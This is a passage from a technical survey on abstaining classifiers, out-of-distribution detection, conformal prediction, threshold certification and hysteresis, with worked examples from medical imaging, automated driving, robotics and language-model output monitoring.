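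The best type of score also varies with the images. *SABRE* (2026) describes a system for choosing among detectors. In its tests, the energy score had an AUROC of 98.5% when the unfamiliar images were nature photographs, but only 43.6% in a test on tissue images. An AUROC below 50% means the score tended to rate familiar tissue as stranger than real outliers. Density detectors stayed reliable in the tissue test.

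Adding an "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs that turn up later. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It correctly assigned bottles and cans to "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups or skyscrapers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong labels

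Even a perfect unfamiliarity score would not identify the wrong labels, because a label can be wrong on a familiar input and right on an unfamiliar one.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | The system accepts a correct label | The system accepts an error |
| Unfamiliar input | The system withholds a correct label | The system withholds an error |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the lower left case with small photographs that were artificially brightened. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. A monitor that rejected every image at the first of these levels would discard about four correct labels for each error it caught. The images also have no obvious brightness at which they become unfamiliar.

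Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses the classifier's errors on familiar ones. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, a detector simulated from the true record of which images came from outside the training distribution missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share missed depends heavily on the mix of inputs. Suppose a classifier gets 7% of familiar inputs wrong and always fails on new classes. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, a perfect detector catches 1,000 of 1,070 errors, or 93%. With 1,000 familiar inputs and only 10 from new classes, it catches 10 of 80, or 12.5%. A system that rarely receives inputs from new classes therefore gets much less protection than such tests suggest.

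On familiar inputs, confidence usually predicts errors better than feature distance does. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) found that confidence separated wrong from right labels on clean CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.92, against 0.82 for feature distance. Combining distance with confidence and a related uncertainty score gave 0.88, so adding distance made error detection worse. The study used one network and a simple distance measure, and it included no unfamiliar images, which are the reason for using a distance score.

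### The fetal ultrasound study

Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, tested the difference on ultrasound images taken in pregnancy. The main classifier identified whether an image showed the abdomen, brain, thigh bone or chest. Uncertainty scores normally come from the main classifier, but the researchers also took them from networks trained to recognise the scanner model, the type of image or the mother's body-mass group. They trained 160 models, five for each combination of eight uncertainty methods and four tasks.

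The first tests measured how well each model's uncertainty picked out images from two unfamiliar sources, another site with similar scanners and African clinics with less advanced scanners and lower image quality. For almost every method, the models trained to recognise scanners did best on both sets, which makes sense because telling scanners apart requires attention to texture and noise. When the unfamiliar images came from the original source but showed other parts of the body, the anatomy models did best by far.

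The researchers then used the same scores to decide when the anatomy classifier should abstain, and measured its accuracy across all levels of coverage. The scanner models generally did worse than the anatomy models, even on images from other sites. An image from an unfamiliar scanner can still show a brain clearly, so withholding its label gains nothing. A scanner model may also identify the scanner with high confidence when the anatomy in the image is hard to make out.

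Wong and colleagues conclude that the choice of model depends on the purpose. A hospital should choose the model that detects shifts best if it wants to know when its images have changed enough to retrain the classifier, or the model with the highest accuracy after abstention if it wants to send doubtful cases to a clinician.

### Combining the two scores

A system that may meet both hard familiar inputs and new classes needs to use both scores. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive the best way to combine them. Let $c_{\text{in}}$ be the cost of withholding a label on a familiar input and $c_{\text{out}}$ the cost of labelling an unfamiliar one. A wrong label on a familiar input costs $1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}}$. Write $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{out}}(x)$ for the density of input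 $x$ among familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and $p_{\max}(x)$ for the top class probability. Giving a label at $x$ has an expected cost of

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,P_{\text{in}}(x)\,(1 - p_{\max}(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,P_{\text{out}}(x),$$

and withholding it costs $c_{\text{in}}\,P_{\text{in}}(x)$. Dividing both by $P_{\text{in}}(x)$ gives the rule: abstain when

$$(1 - c_{\text{in}} - c_{\text{out}})\,(1 - p_{\max}(x)) + c_{\text{out}}\,\frac{P_{\text{out}}(x)}{P_{\text{in}}(x)} > c_{\text{in}}.$$

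If $c_{\text{out}}$ is zero, the second term disappears and Chow's rule remains. If $c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$, the first term disappears and the rule depends only on how unfamiliar the input is.

In effect, the confidence threshold rises with unfamiliarity. If $c_{\text{in}} = 0.1$, $c_{\text{out}} = 0.4$ and the density ratio is $r$, the system abstains when $p_{\max}$ is below $0.8 + 0.8r$. This threshold is 0.80 when $r = 0$ and 0.88 when $r = 0.1$. When $r$ is above 0.25, the threshold exceeds 1, so the system always abstains.

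The true probabilities and densities are unknown, so the method uses estimates. It takes the confidence from the softmax output and uses an existing unfamiliarity score in place of the density ratio. The designer adjusts one setting until the system's abstention rate reaches the allowed limit. If a deployed system has collected unlabelled inputs, some of them unfamiliar, the designer can train a second output to estimate the ratio instead of using an existing score.

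The results depend on which unfamiliarity score is used. The table shows the average risk over all coverages for an ImageNet network, where lower is better. Half of the test images were unfamiliar. The residual score measures the part of the features outside their main directions of variation, and the L1 score measures the overall size of the features.

| Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | Plug-in, residual | Plug-in, L1 |
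|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.337 |
| Places (scenes) | 0.227 | 0.191 | 0.261 |
| Texture | 0.220 | 0.252 | 0.270 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.378 | 0.333 |

The plug-in rule beat confidence alone on five of the eight sets of unfamiliar images when it used the residual score, and on none when it used the L1 score. The rule is optimal when its inputs are exact, but a poor estimate of the ratio can make it perform worse than a rule that ignores unfamiliarity.

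*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) retested the rule and found even less benefit. With the residual score, the rule lowered average risk by about 3% on CIFAR-100 when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, and raised it by about 4% in the same kind of test on ImageNet. The paper proposes two separate thresholds, so that the system gives a label only if familiarity and confidence are both high enough. On CIFAR-100, the best pair of scores cut average risk by 15% for very different images but only 3% for similar ones.

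Those reductions are optimistic, because the measure uses the thresholds that work best on the test data. In a more realistic trial, the researchers chose thresholds with one set of unfamiliar images and tested them with another. The F1 score, which is higher when more correct labels and fewer wrong ones are accepted, was 24.4 for confidence alone and 26.0 for the pair. The best thresholds for the new images would have given 31.9.

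Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, explain why many methods that combine feature distance with confidence gain so little. Feature distances mostly measure how well an input fits one class rather than another, which the confidence score already reflects. Their method removes the 512 main directions of variation from the features and measures distance in the remainder, using only training examples of the predicted class. Combined with confidence, this score matched or improved on confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains can be very small, such as 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points of AUROC for two versions of the same network, with the larger gain where confidence had been less reliable.

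### A monitor of driving conditions

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) measures how many crashes a monitor would prevent and how often it would interrupt the drive, which AUROC does not show. The monitor uses weather, type of road, time of day, brightness, contrast, clearness and blur to predict when an object detector will miss something. From 6,127 road images, it learned ten groups of conditions, two of them unreliable. One of the two was clear nights on city streets with poor visibility. The researchers barred the detector from both unreliable groups and tested monitors on the permitted conditions, which covered 87% of a further 2,626 images.

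The study counts an error as hazardous if the detector missed a stopped car ahead. It rates each monitor on three measures, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with a hazardous error on which the monitor intervened, residual hazard is the share with a hazardous error that it missed, and availability cost is the share on which it intervened without a hazardous error. The table gives all three per 1,000 images.

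| Monitor | Hazards prevented | Hazards left | Needless interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 2.3 | 431 |
| Naive Bayes | 2.2 | 3.5 | 391 |
| Decision tree | 1.1 | 3.8 | 396 |
| Neural network | 4.8 | 0.9 | 769 |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 0.0 | 5.0 | 32 |

The neural network prevented the most hazards, but it intervened needlessly about 160 times for each hazard it prevented. Salvi and colleagues' own monitor made the fewest needless interventions, 32 per 1,000 images, but prevented no hazards. At 10 images a second, that rate would average one needless intervention every three seconds, although they would probably come in clusters. Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor improves safety by reducing residual hazard, but these figures do not support that.

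The comparison is also weak because the test contained only about a dozen hazardous images. Every hazard is either prevented or left, so the first two columns should add up to the same total for every monitor. The totals range from 3.8 to 5.7, which suggests that the monitors did not all face the same images. A more basic limit is that a monitor of this type gives the same answer for any two images taken under the same conditions, even if the detector missed a car in only one of them.

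### Adversarial inputs

An attacker can alter an input slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, and such an adversarial input may look entirely familiar to a person. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting the alteration is closely linked to labelling the altered input correctly, although detection seems easier. A detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ around an input if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. Any such detector can be used to build a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$.

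The classifier runs the detector on the altered input $\hat{x}$ and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that input. The search must succeed, because the original input $x$ is in range and the detector accepts it. The input it finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and $\hat{x}$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so that input is within $\epsilon$ of $x$, where every label the detector gives is correct.

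Conversely, a classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$, if the detector rejects any input within $\epsilon/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently.

Tramèr checked 14 published detectors using the result that a detector's robust accuracy at one distance implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half that distance. For 12 of the 14, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any then known. One detector from 2019 had a reported robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against attackers who adapt to the detector, and later attacks broke many of them. For defences with mathematical proofs, the figures matched the theory well, with 39% for a classifier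 and 37% for a detector at twice the distance.

The proof's construction searches every input near $\hat{x}$, which is not feasible for a neural network, so a fast robust detector could exist even if every equally robust classifier were too slow to use. Tramèr considers an efficient version implausible, at least with this method. However, the construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by a lack of data rather than computing power. If so, a strong claim for a detector deserves as much doubt as the matching claim for a classifier. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which the size of two combined changes is at most the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for stickers, the size of the altered patch, does not have this property, so the result does not cover a sticker on a stop sign.

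## Choosing a threshold with a statistical guarantee

An accuracy-coverage curve shows how well a classifier did at each threshold on one set of data. A threshold picked from the curve may have done well on that data by luck, especially if the designer compared many thresholds. Testing it on fresh labelled cases limits the chance of approving a bad threshold.

### Testing a threshold on held-out cases

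Suppose a clinic wants at most 10% of the labels it accepts to be wrong, and will tolerate a 5% chance of approving a threshold that breaks this limit. The test has five steps.

1. Fix the classifier, the confidence score and the threshold.
2. Collect new labelled cases from the population that the classifier will serve.
3. Count the cases that the classifier accepts, $n$, and the errors among them, $E$.
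4. Find the error rate $u$ at which $E$ or fewer errors would have only a 5% chance of occurring.
5. Approve the threshold if $u$ is at most 10%.

Step 4 uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors in $n$ independent cases:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{E} \binom{n}{i} u^i (1-u)^{n-i} = 0.05.$$

The solution $u$ is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. With 10 errors in 200 accepted cases, the observed error rate is 5% and the bound is 8.3%, so the threshold passes. With 15 errors, the threshold fails because the bound is 11.3%, even though the observed rate of 7.5% is under the 10% limit. With no errors, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted cases to pass, because $0.9^{28}$ is 0.052, just above the 0.05 cutoff, and $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047.

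If the clinic tests 50 thresholds this way and keeps whichever one passes, the 5% limit no longer holds. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by fixing the order of the thresholds in advance. The procedure tests them from strict to lenient, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. It can approve a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If no threshold passes, the system abstains on everything.

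If the clinic repeated the procedure many times with newly drawn test cases, it would approve a threshold with a true error rate above 10% in at most 5% of the repetitions. The 10% is an average over accepted cases, so the error rate for a rare disease or a small group of patients can be much higher. The calculation also assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases in use, so 200 consecutive video frames of one junction can't be counted as 200 independent cases.

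### How many cases a certificate needs

A good threshold can fail the test because there are too few cases. Priye and colleagues call the chance of passing "availability" and calculate it exactly. It is the probability that $n$ accepted cases with a true error rate of $r$ produce at most $e^*$ errors, where $e^*$ is the largest number of errors that still passes. With 179 accepted cases, $e^*$ is 11, and a classifier with a true error rate of 5% passes about 80% of the time.

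Certifying several groups separately takes more data. To keep the total chance of a wrong approval at 5%, the designer divides that 5% among the groups, so each of 50 groups gets 0.1%. The table shows how many accepted cases each group needs for an 80% chance of passing when the error limit is 10%.

| Groups | True error rate | Accepted cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
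| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Going from one group to 500 roughly triples the number of accepted cases each group needs. The distance between the true error rate and the limit matters much more, because the number of cases needed grows roughly with the inverse square of that distance. For 50 groups, the total is 22,500 accepted cases at a true error rate of 5% and about 670,000 at 9%. These totals exclude the cases on which the classifier abstains, which the designer also has to collect.

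Merging groups reduces the amount of data needed. In simulations with known error rates, the best merging raised coverage by 15.7 percentage points compared with merging groups so that each had a similar number of cases. When Priye and colleagues estimated the error rates from data, direct optimisation gained only 0.5 points. Proposing groupings on one part of the data and choosing among them on another gained 6.0 points. But this method beat random groupings by only 2.1 points on average, and the median improvement over them was zero.

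Merged groups may also be meaningless to the people who need the guarantee. In tests on a classifier of voice-assistant requests, forbidding merges across 18 named topics lowered coverage by 17 to 25 points. A hospital that must certify each patient group separately can't merge across those groups either.

Priye and colleagues also measured coverage on four other tasks, using one trained model for each. The table compares a single certificate with separate certificates for the smallest groups.

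| Task and number of smallest groups | Accuracy on all cases | 80% target: one / separate | 90% target: one / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by a language model (4) | 83% | 79% / 41% | 17% / 9% |
| Blocking of toxic comments (5) | 89% | 100% / 91% | 97% / 85% |
| Skin lesions (7) | 86% | 100% / 72% | 52% / 46% |
| Film recommendations (18) | 76% | 65% / 47% | 32% / 4% |

The skin-lesion classifier could label every case at the 80% target, but only about half at 90%. Certifying each group separately does not always lower coverage, because each group also gets its own threshold. At the 90% target, skin-lesion coverage was 58% with five groups, higher than with one group or seven.

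### Sets of labels

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and controls how often the set contains the true one. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, use it to predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Each possible label gets a score of one minus its estimated probability. The designer computes the score of the true label for $n$ held-out patients, sorts these scores, and takes as the threshold $q$ the one at position

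$$r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted share of sets that miss the true label. A new patient's set contains every label with a score of at most $q$.

With 99 held-out patients and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If a new patient comes from the same population, their true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the lowest 90. This argument doesn't require accurate probabilities, but it does require exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. In papers on the method, "coverage" means the share of sets that contain the true label, here 90%, and not the share of inputs that get a label.

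If $q$ is 0.7, a label needs a probability of at least 0.3, so a patient with a 45% risk of death gets both labels, which counts as undetermined. If $q$ is 0.35, a label needs at least 0.65, so the same patient gets an empty set, which is also undetermined.

*Classification with Reject Option* treats a set with two labels as a sign of ambiguity and an empty set as a sign of novelty. Whether this is right depends on the score. If the scores are two probabilities that add up to 1, the set is empty only when both are near 0.5, so it signals ambiguity. The paper's example uses the distance to the nearest example of each class, so an empty set does mean that the input resembles neither class.

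The error rate among single labels can be much higher than $\varepsilon$. With two classes, an empty set always misses the true label and a set with both labels never does. All other misses are therefore wrong single labels, and their error rate is

$$\sigma = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{single})}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, no sets are empty and 40% contain one label, then 12.5% of the single labels are wrong. A designer can estimate this rate by counting the empty and single-label sets, without knowing the true labels, as long as the cases are exchangeable. A small calibration set requires a further correction, which *Classification with Reject Option* says earlier papers left out.

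*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) objects that conformal prediction gives no guarantee for single-label sets, and recommends certifying a selective classifier instead. The formula does not refute this, because after the designer chooses $\varepsilon$, the single-label error rate still depends on how many sets contain one label. The binomial test is more suitable when the system acts only on single labels, because it bounds that error rate directly.

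*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* reports that conformal prediction reduced errors in detecting cancer from 14 to 1 in 794 prostate biopsies and flagged 22% as unreliable. On atypical tissue, it reduced errors from 44 to 3 but flagged 80% of cases. That left about 36 cases with a usable answer, so if all three errors were among them, about 8% of those answers were wrong.

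The sets can also have good coverage on average but often miss a particular disease. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) tested a skin-image model on images from a different source. One existing conformal method included the true diagnosis in 96.4% of accepted cases overall, but in only 77.0% of cases of actinic keratosis, a precancerous condition. They raised this to 97.0% by setting separate thresholds for diseases with poor validation results.

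You et al. also calibrated separately for patients with and without a chosen measurement on record. When they pooled the test patients, this reduced the gap between the 90% target and the coverage of the group furthest from it by a median of 1.9 points. When they examined each hospital separately in the multi-hospital data, the gain shrank for all three of their models and became a loss for one. In pooled data, a hospital whose prediction sets miss too rarely can offset one whose sets miss too often. Group thresholds also cannot correct for a change in a group's scores at the new hospital.

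### Reweighting the calibration cases

Priye and colleagues tested what happens to a certificate when the inputs change. Their classifier sorted requests to a virtual assistant. In the original data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope, meaning they fit none of the supported topics. When this share rose to 30%, the precision of accepted labels fell to 75.3%, below the 90% target.

Reweighting corrects for this change by weighting each old case by its type's new share of requests divided by its old share. An out-of-scope request gets a weight of 30/6.25, or 4.8, and a supported request gets 70/93.75, or about 0.75. Suppose a threshold accepted 960 supported requests, 30 of them errors, and 40 out-of-scope requests, all of them errors. The unweighted error rate is 7%, but the weighted rate is about 24%, so the threshold is too low for the new conditions.

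With exact weights, precision rose to 93.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. With weights estimated by a second classifier trained to tell old requests from new ones, precision was 86.7%, below the target, and coverage was 68.7%. Coverage was higher partly because the threshold was still too low.

Weighted conformal prediction, which *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced, applies the same idea to sets of labels. Each calibration case gets the weight

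$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{cal}}(x)},$$

the probability of its input in use divided by the probability in the calibration data. The threshold is then the score below which the required share of the total weight lies, counting the new input's own weight as well. If 20% of the calibration images show night scenes but 60% of those in use do, each night image has a weight of 3 and each day image 0.5. A hundred such images are then about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones, because a few night images dominate the result.

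*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) points out that the method requires the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, and the designer to know the weights or be able to estimate them well. Estimating them is hard for images, which have thousands of pixels. *JAWS* (2022) adds the condition that any input that can occur in use must also be possible in the calibration data. For example, if the calibration data contains no night images, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

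*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that, in some large-sample cases, estimated weights give less variable results than the true weights if they come from a simple formula fitted to data that include the calibration inputs. Estimating the weights this way does not help if the formula is badly wrong.

Reweighting cannot correct a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors. They left the inputs and their frequencies unchanged, so every weight was 1 and reweighting had no effect. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 91.3%, with 51.7% coverage. At 10%, no threshold passed in any run.

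New labels help only if someone notices they are needed. A monitor that checked the true labels of 5% of requests detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks. While the change went undetected, the system kept labeling requests under a certificate that no longer applied.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

If true labels keep arriving, the system can correct its threshold without estimating how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed miss rate $\varepsilon$ in the calculation of the threshold with a value $\varepsilon_t$ that changes after every case:

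$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.005, a miss lowers $\varepsilon_t$ by 0.0045, which makes later sets larger. A set that contains the true label raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances nine successes.

The long-run miss rate approaches 10% for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses. If $\varepsilon_t$ falls below zero, the system outputs every label. It then cannot miss, so $\varepsilon_t$ rises again. An output of no labels at all has the opposite effect at the other end. Because $\varepsilon_t$ stays within narrow limits, the total of its upward and downward steps must nearly cancel. After $T$ cases, the observed miss rate differs from $\varepsilon$ by at most

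$$\frac{\max(\varepsilon_1, 1-\varepsilon_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.005$, this is 18.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000. Increasing the step size $\gamma$ to 0.05 reduces the first figure to 1.9 points, but makes each adjustment ten times as large, so the sets may swing between too large and too small.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of share prices. With a fixed miss rate, the intervals failed to contain the true volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive intervals' coverage stayed close to the 90% target over two-year periods. They showed results for four of the 12 shares they examined, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and reported that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

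*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the ordinary conformal one, because it covers only the average over the stream. A system could miss nothing for nine hours and everything in the tenth, and still have a miss rate of 10%, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that a car is safe in any given hour.

The need for true labels is an even greater obstacle in a car, because nobody tells it the real colour of each traffic light after each frame. In a clinic, the true diagnosis may arrive weeks later. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) argues that what matters is whether the old result is still informative about the current case. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) notes that, for stable data, shrinking the steps at a suitable rate keeps the long-run guarantee and lets the threshold settle.

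### PQ learning

PQ learning does not need labels from the new conditions or any limit on how far the inputs have changed. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced it for a learner that has labelled examples from a distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from another distribution, $Q$. With high probability, the learner must satisfy

$$\text{share of } P \text{ rejected} + \text{share of } Q \text{ accepted and mislabelled} \le \epsilon.$$

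*Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021) explains why the limit on rejections applies to the old inputs, drawn from $P$. If the new inputs, drawn from $Q$, are completely different, a learner may have to reject them all, so no learner can guarantee a low rejection rate on $Q$. Rejecting every input would prevent all errors on $Q$, but the limit on $P$ rules that out.

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier. It then searches for another rule that agrees with the classifier on the training examples but disagrees on many of the new inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree and repeats the search until it finds no such rule.

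This works because the true labelling rule is among the candidates. If the classifier were wrong on many accepted new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs while agreeing with it on the training examples, so the search could not have ended. The algorithm rejects few inputs from $P$ because each rule it uses agrees with the classifier on nearly all the training data.

The rejection rate on new inputs is at most the rate on $P$ plus the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. This distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the system rejects 1% of inputs from $P$ and the distance is 0.3, it rejects at most 31% of new inputs.

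The error limit is also weaker than it looks, because it applies to errors as a share of all new inputs, including those the system rejects. If the system rejects 90% of inputs and mislabels 1% of them, one in ten of the labels it gives is wrong. A designer who needs a low selective risk has to set a much smaller $\epsilon$, which takes many more examples because the error in the guarantee shrinks only with the square root of their number.

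Rejectron needs a batch of new inputs to decide what to reject. If it decided without one, an attacker could find a single mistake and repeat it until the classifier got most inputs wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues simulated this attack with handwritten letters, and a simple version of their method rejected mostly the attacker's images. A car cannot wait for a batch before it brakes, but its manufacturer could use one day's recordings to update the rejection rule for the next.

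The guarantee also assumes that the labelling rule is the same in both settings and belongs to a known class of rules. If the best available rule is wrong on a share $\eta$ of inputs, no algorithm can in general keep errors and rejections below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$, which is around 10% when $\eta$ is 1%. The search for disagreeing rules also requires finding the best rule in the class, which training a large neural network does not guarantee.

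### Stopping partway through a sequence

A driving system makes a sequence of decisions, and each one affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends PQ learning to a system that imitates an expert. The system has recordings of what the expert saw and did in the old setting, but only of what the expert saw in the new one. For example, dashcam videos from another city show the road but not the driver's steering.

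Applying Rejectron separately at each step would be wasteful, because all the steps have to share the error allowance. The number of recordings needed then grows with the square of the sequence's length, so a sequence ten times as long needs a hundred times as many.

Goel and colleagues' algorithm, SeqRejectron, evaluates the sequence as a whole. It collects validators, which are alternative driving rules that also reproduce all of the expert's recorded actions. The system follows its own rule as long as every validator gives the same action, and stops the first time one differs.

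Suppose the algorithm draws 19 validators and one further rule at random from the same pool. Each of the 20 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the system, so the chance that the further rule disagrees before any of the validators does is at most 1 in 20, however long the sequence is. The number of recordings needed also does not grow with the sequence's length when the total loss over a sequence has a fixed limit and one rule applies at every step.

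When experts act partly at random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the rules' action probabilities and stops when the total crosses a limit. Goel and colleagues also analyse a version in which the expert takes over after the stop, so the system must avoid handing over a situation that is already beyond recovery.

This version was tested on a simulated lunar lander, using 30 labelled flights in still air and 30 unlabelled flights in wind. At a suitable limit, the system almost never handed over in still air but often did in wind, which improved performance in wind. The test used three validators, chosen with a faster approximation of the algorithm's proven method, so the theorem does not cover the tested system.

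### One threshold for a whole stream

An alarm that checks every frame has many chances to go off by mistake. If each frame independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 100 frames is 99.4%. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares two ways of controlling the risk of a false alarm over the whole stream.

The Bonferroni method divides the 5% among the frames, so each of 100 frames gets 0.05%. At that level, the conformal threshold is infinite with fewer than 1,999 calibration streams, so the alarm can never sound. The other method sets the threshold from the highest score in each calibration stream. A stream crosses a threshold at some point exactly when its highest score does, so this controls the risk for the whole stream. This method needs only 19 calibration streams for a finite threshold.

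Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use this principle to stop a language model while it is producing a wrong or harmful answer. A second model scores the safety of the answer after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score first drops below a threshold $\lambda$. For each $\lambda$, they count the safe calibration answers that would have set off an alarm at any step. They choose the largest $\lambda$ that satisfies

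$$\frac{\text{false alarms} + 1}{n + 1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $n$ is the number of safe calibration answers. With 199 answers and a 5% limit, this allows nine false alarms.

This rule keeps the false-alarm rate below 5% on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still give a higher rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter rule that requires an upper confidence bound below the limit. At 95% confidence, the exact binomial bound would allow only four false alarms in 199 answers, though their experiments use a slightly different bound.

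On mathematical problems, both rules kept false alarms within their limits and detected wrong solutions after about half the steps. A more complex method caught more wrong solutions, but much later. Detection also depended heavily on the quality of the score. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of wrong solutions with scores from a specialised checking model, compared with about 50% when it used the language model's own word probabilities.

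*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) applies the same calibration to a failure monitor for a two-armed robot. The monitor smooths its score over the last 50 readings and takes the maximum for each task. It is calibrated only on successful tasks, so the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. According to the paper, sensor drift, worn hardware or changed surroundings can invalidate even the false-alarm limit.

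*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) presents another robot monitor and counts a detection as early only if the alarm comes no later than the failure. One of its calibration procedures chooses the threshold with the most early detections among those that pass its test, and abstains if none passes.

The calibration streams also need to be as long as the streams the classifier will see in use. A threshold that causes false alarms on 5% of one-hour drives will cause them on more than 5% of eight-hour drives, because a longer drive has more chances to reach a high score.

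## Hysteresis: two thresholds, delays and counts

Even a carefully chosen threshold does not prevent flicker when the score stays close to it. Hysteresis reduces flicker by setting a separate threshold for leaving a state, by waiting for several frames, or by adding up evidence over time.

### Two thresholds

Take an output with two states, "alarm" and "no alarm", and a deadband between them. Let $a$ be the probability that a frame's score is above the upper threshold, which starts the alarm, and $b$ the probability that it is below the lower one, which ends it. If frames are independent, the next state depends only on the present state:

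| State now | Chance of "no alarm" next | Chance of "alarm" next |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | $1-a$ | $a$ |
| Alarm | $b$ | $1-b$ |

Let $\pi$ be the share of time in the alarm state. Over a long period, the output enters the alarm state as often as it leaves it, so $(1-\pi)a = \pi b$, which gives

$$\pi = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The number of switches per frame is the rate of entering plus the rate of leaving:

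$$(1-\pi)a + \pi b = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

If the score is centred on a single threshold, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5 and the output switches 0.5 times per frame, or 15 times a second at 30 frames a second. A deadband that lowers both probabilities to 0.1 cuts this to 0.1 switches per frame, or three a second.

The required width of the deadband depends on the noise. If the score is normally distributed, the thresholds must be 1.28 standard deviations above and below the average to make $a$ and $b$ equal 0.1. For a score with a standard deviation of 0.1, that puts them about 0.26 apart. A deadband of 0.05 would still leave 0.4 switches per frame.

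Industrial guidelines instead recommend fixed deadbands, which Naghoosi (2011) lists in *Alarm Limits, Deadbands and Chattering* as 1% for temperature, 2% for pressure and 5% for flow and level. Naghoosi argues that no single rule suits every signal because noise differs between signals, and that designers should use each signal's own history.

Alarm engineers usually lower the exit threshold and leave the upper one unchanged. This does little against isolated false alarms. If normal scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the alarm starts at 2, a normal score above 2 still triggers it, however low the exit threshold is.

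| Exit threshold | Share of time in false alarm | Switches per 100 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (no deadband) | 2.3% | 4.4 |
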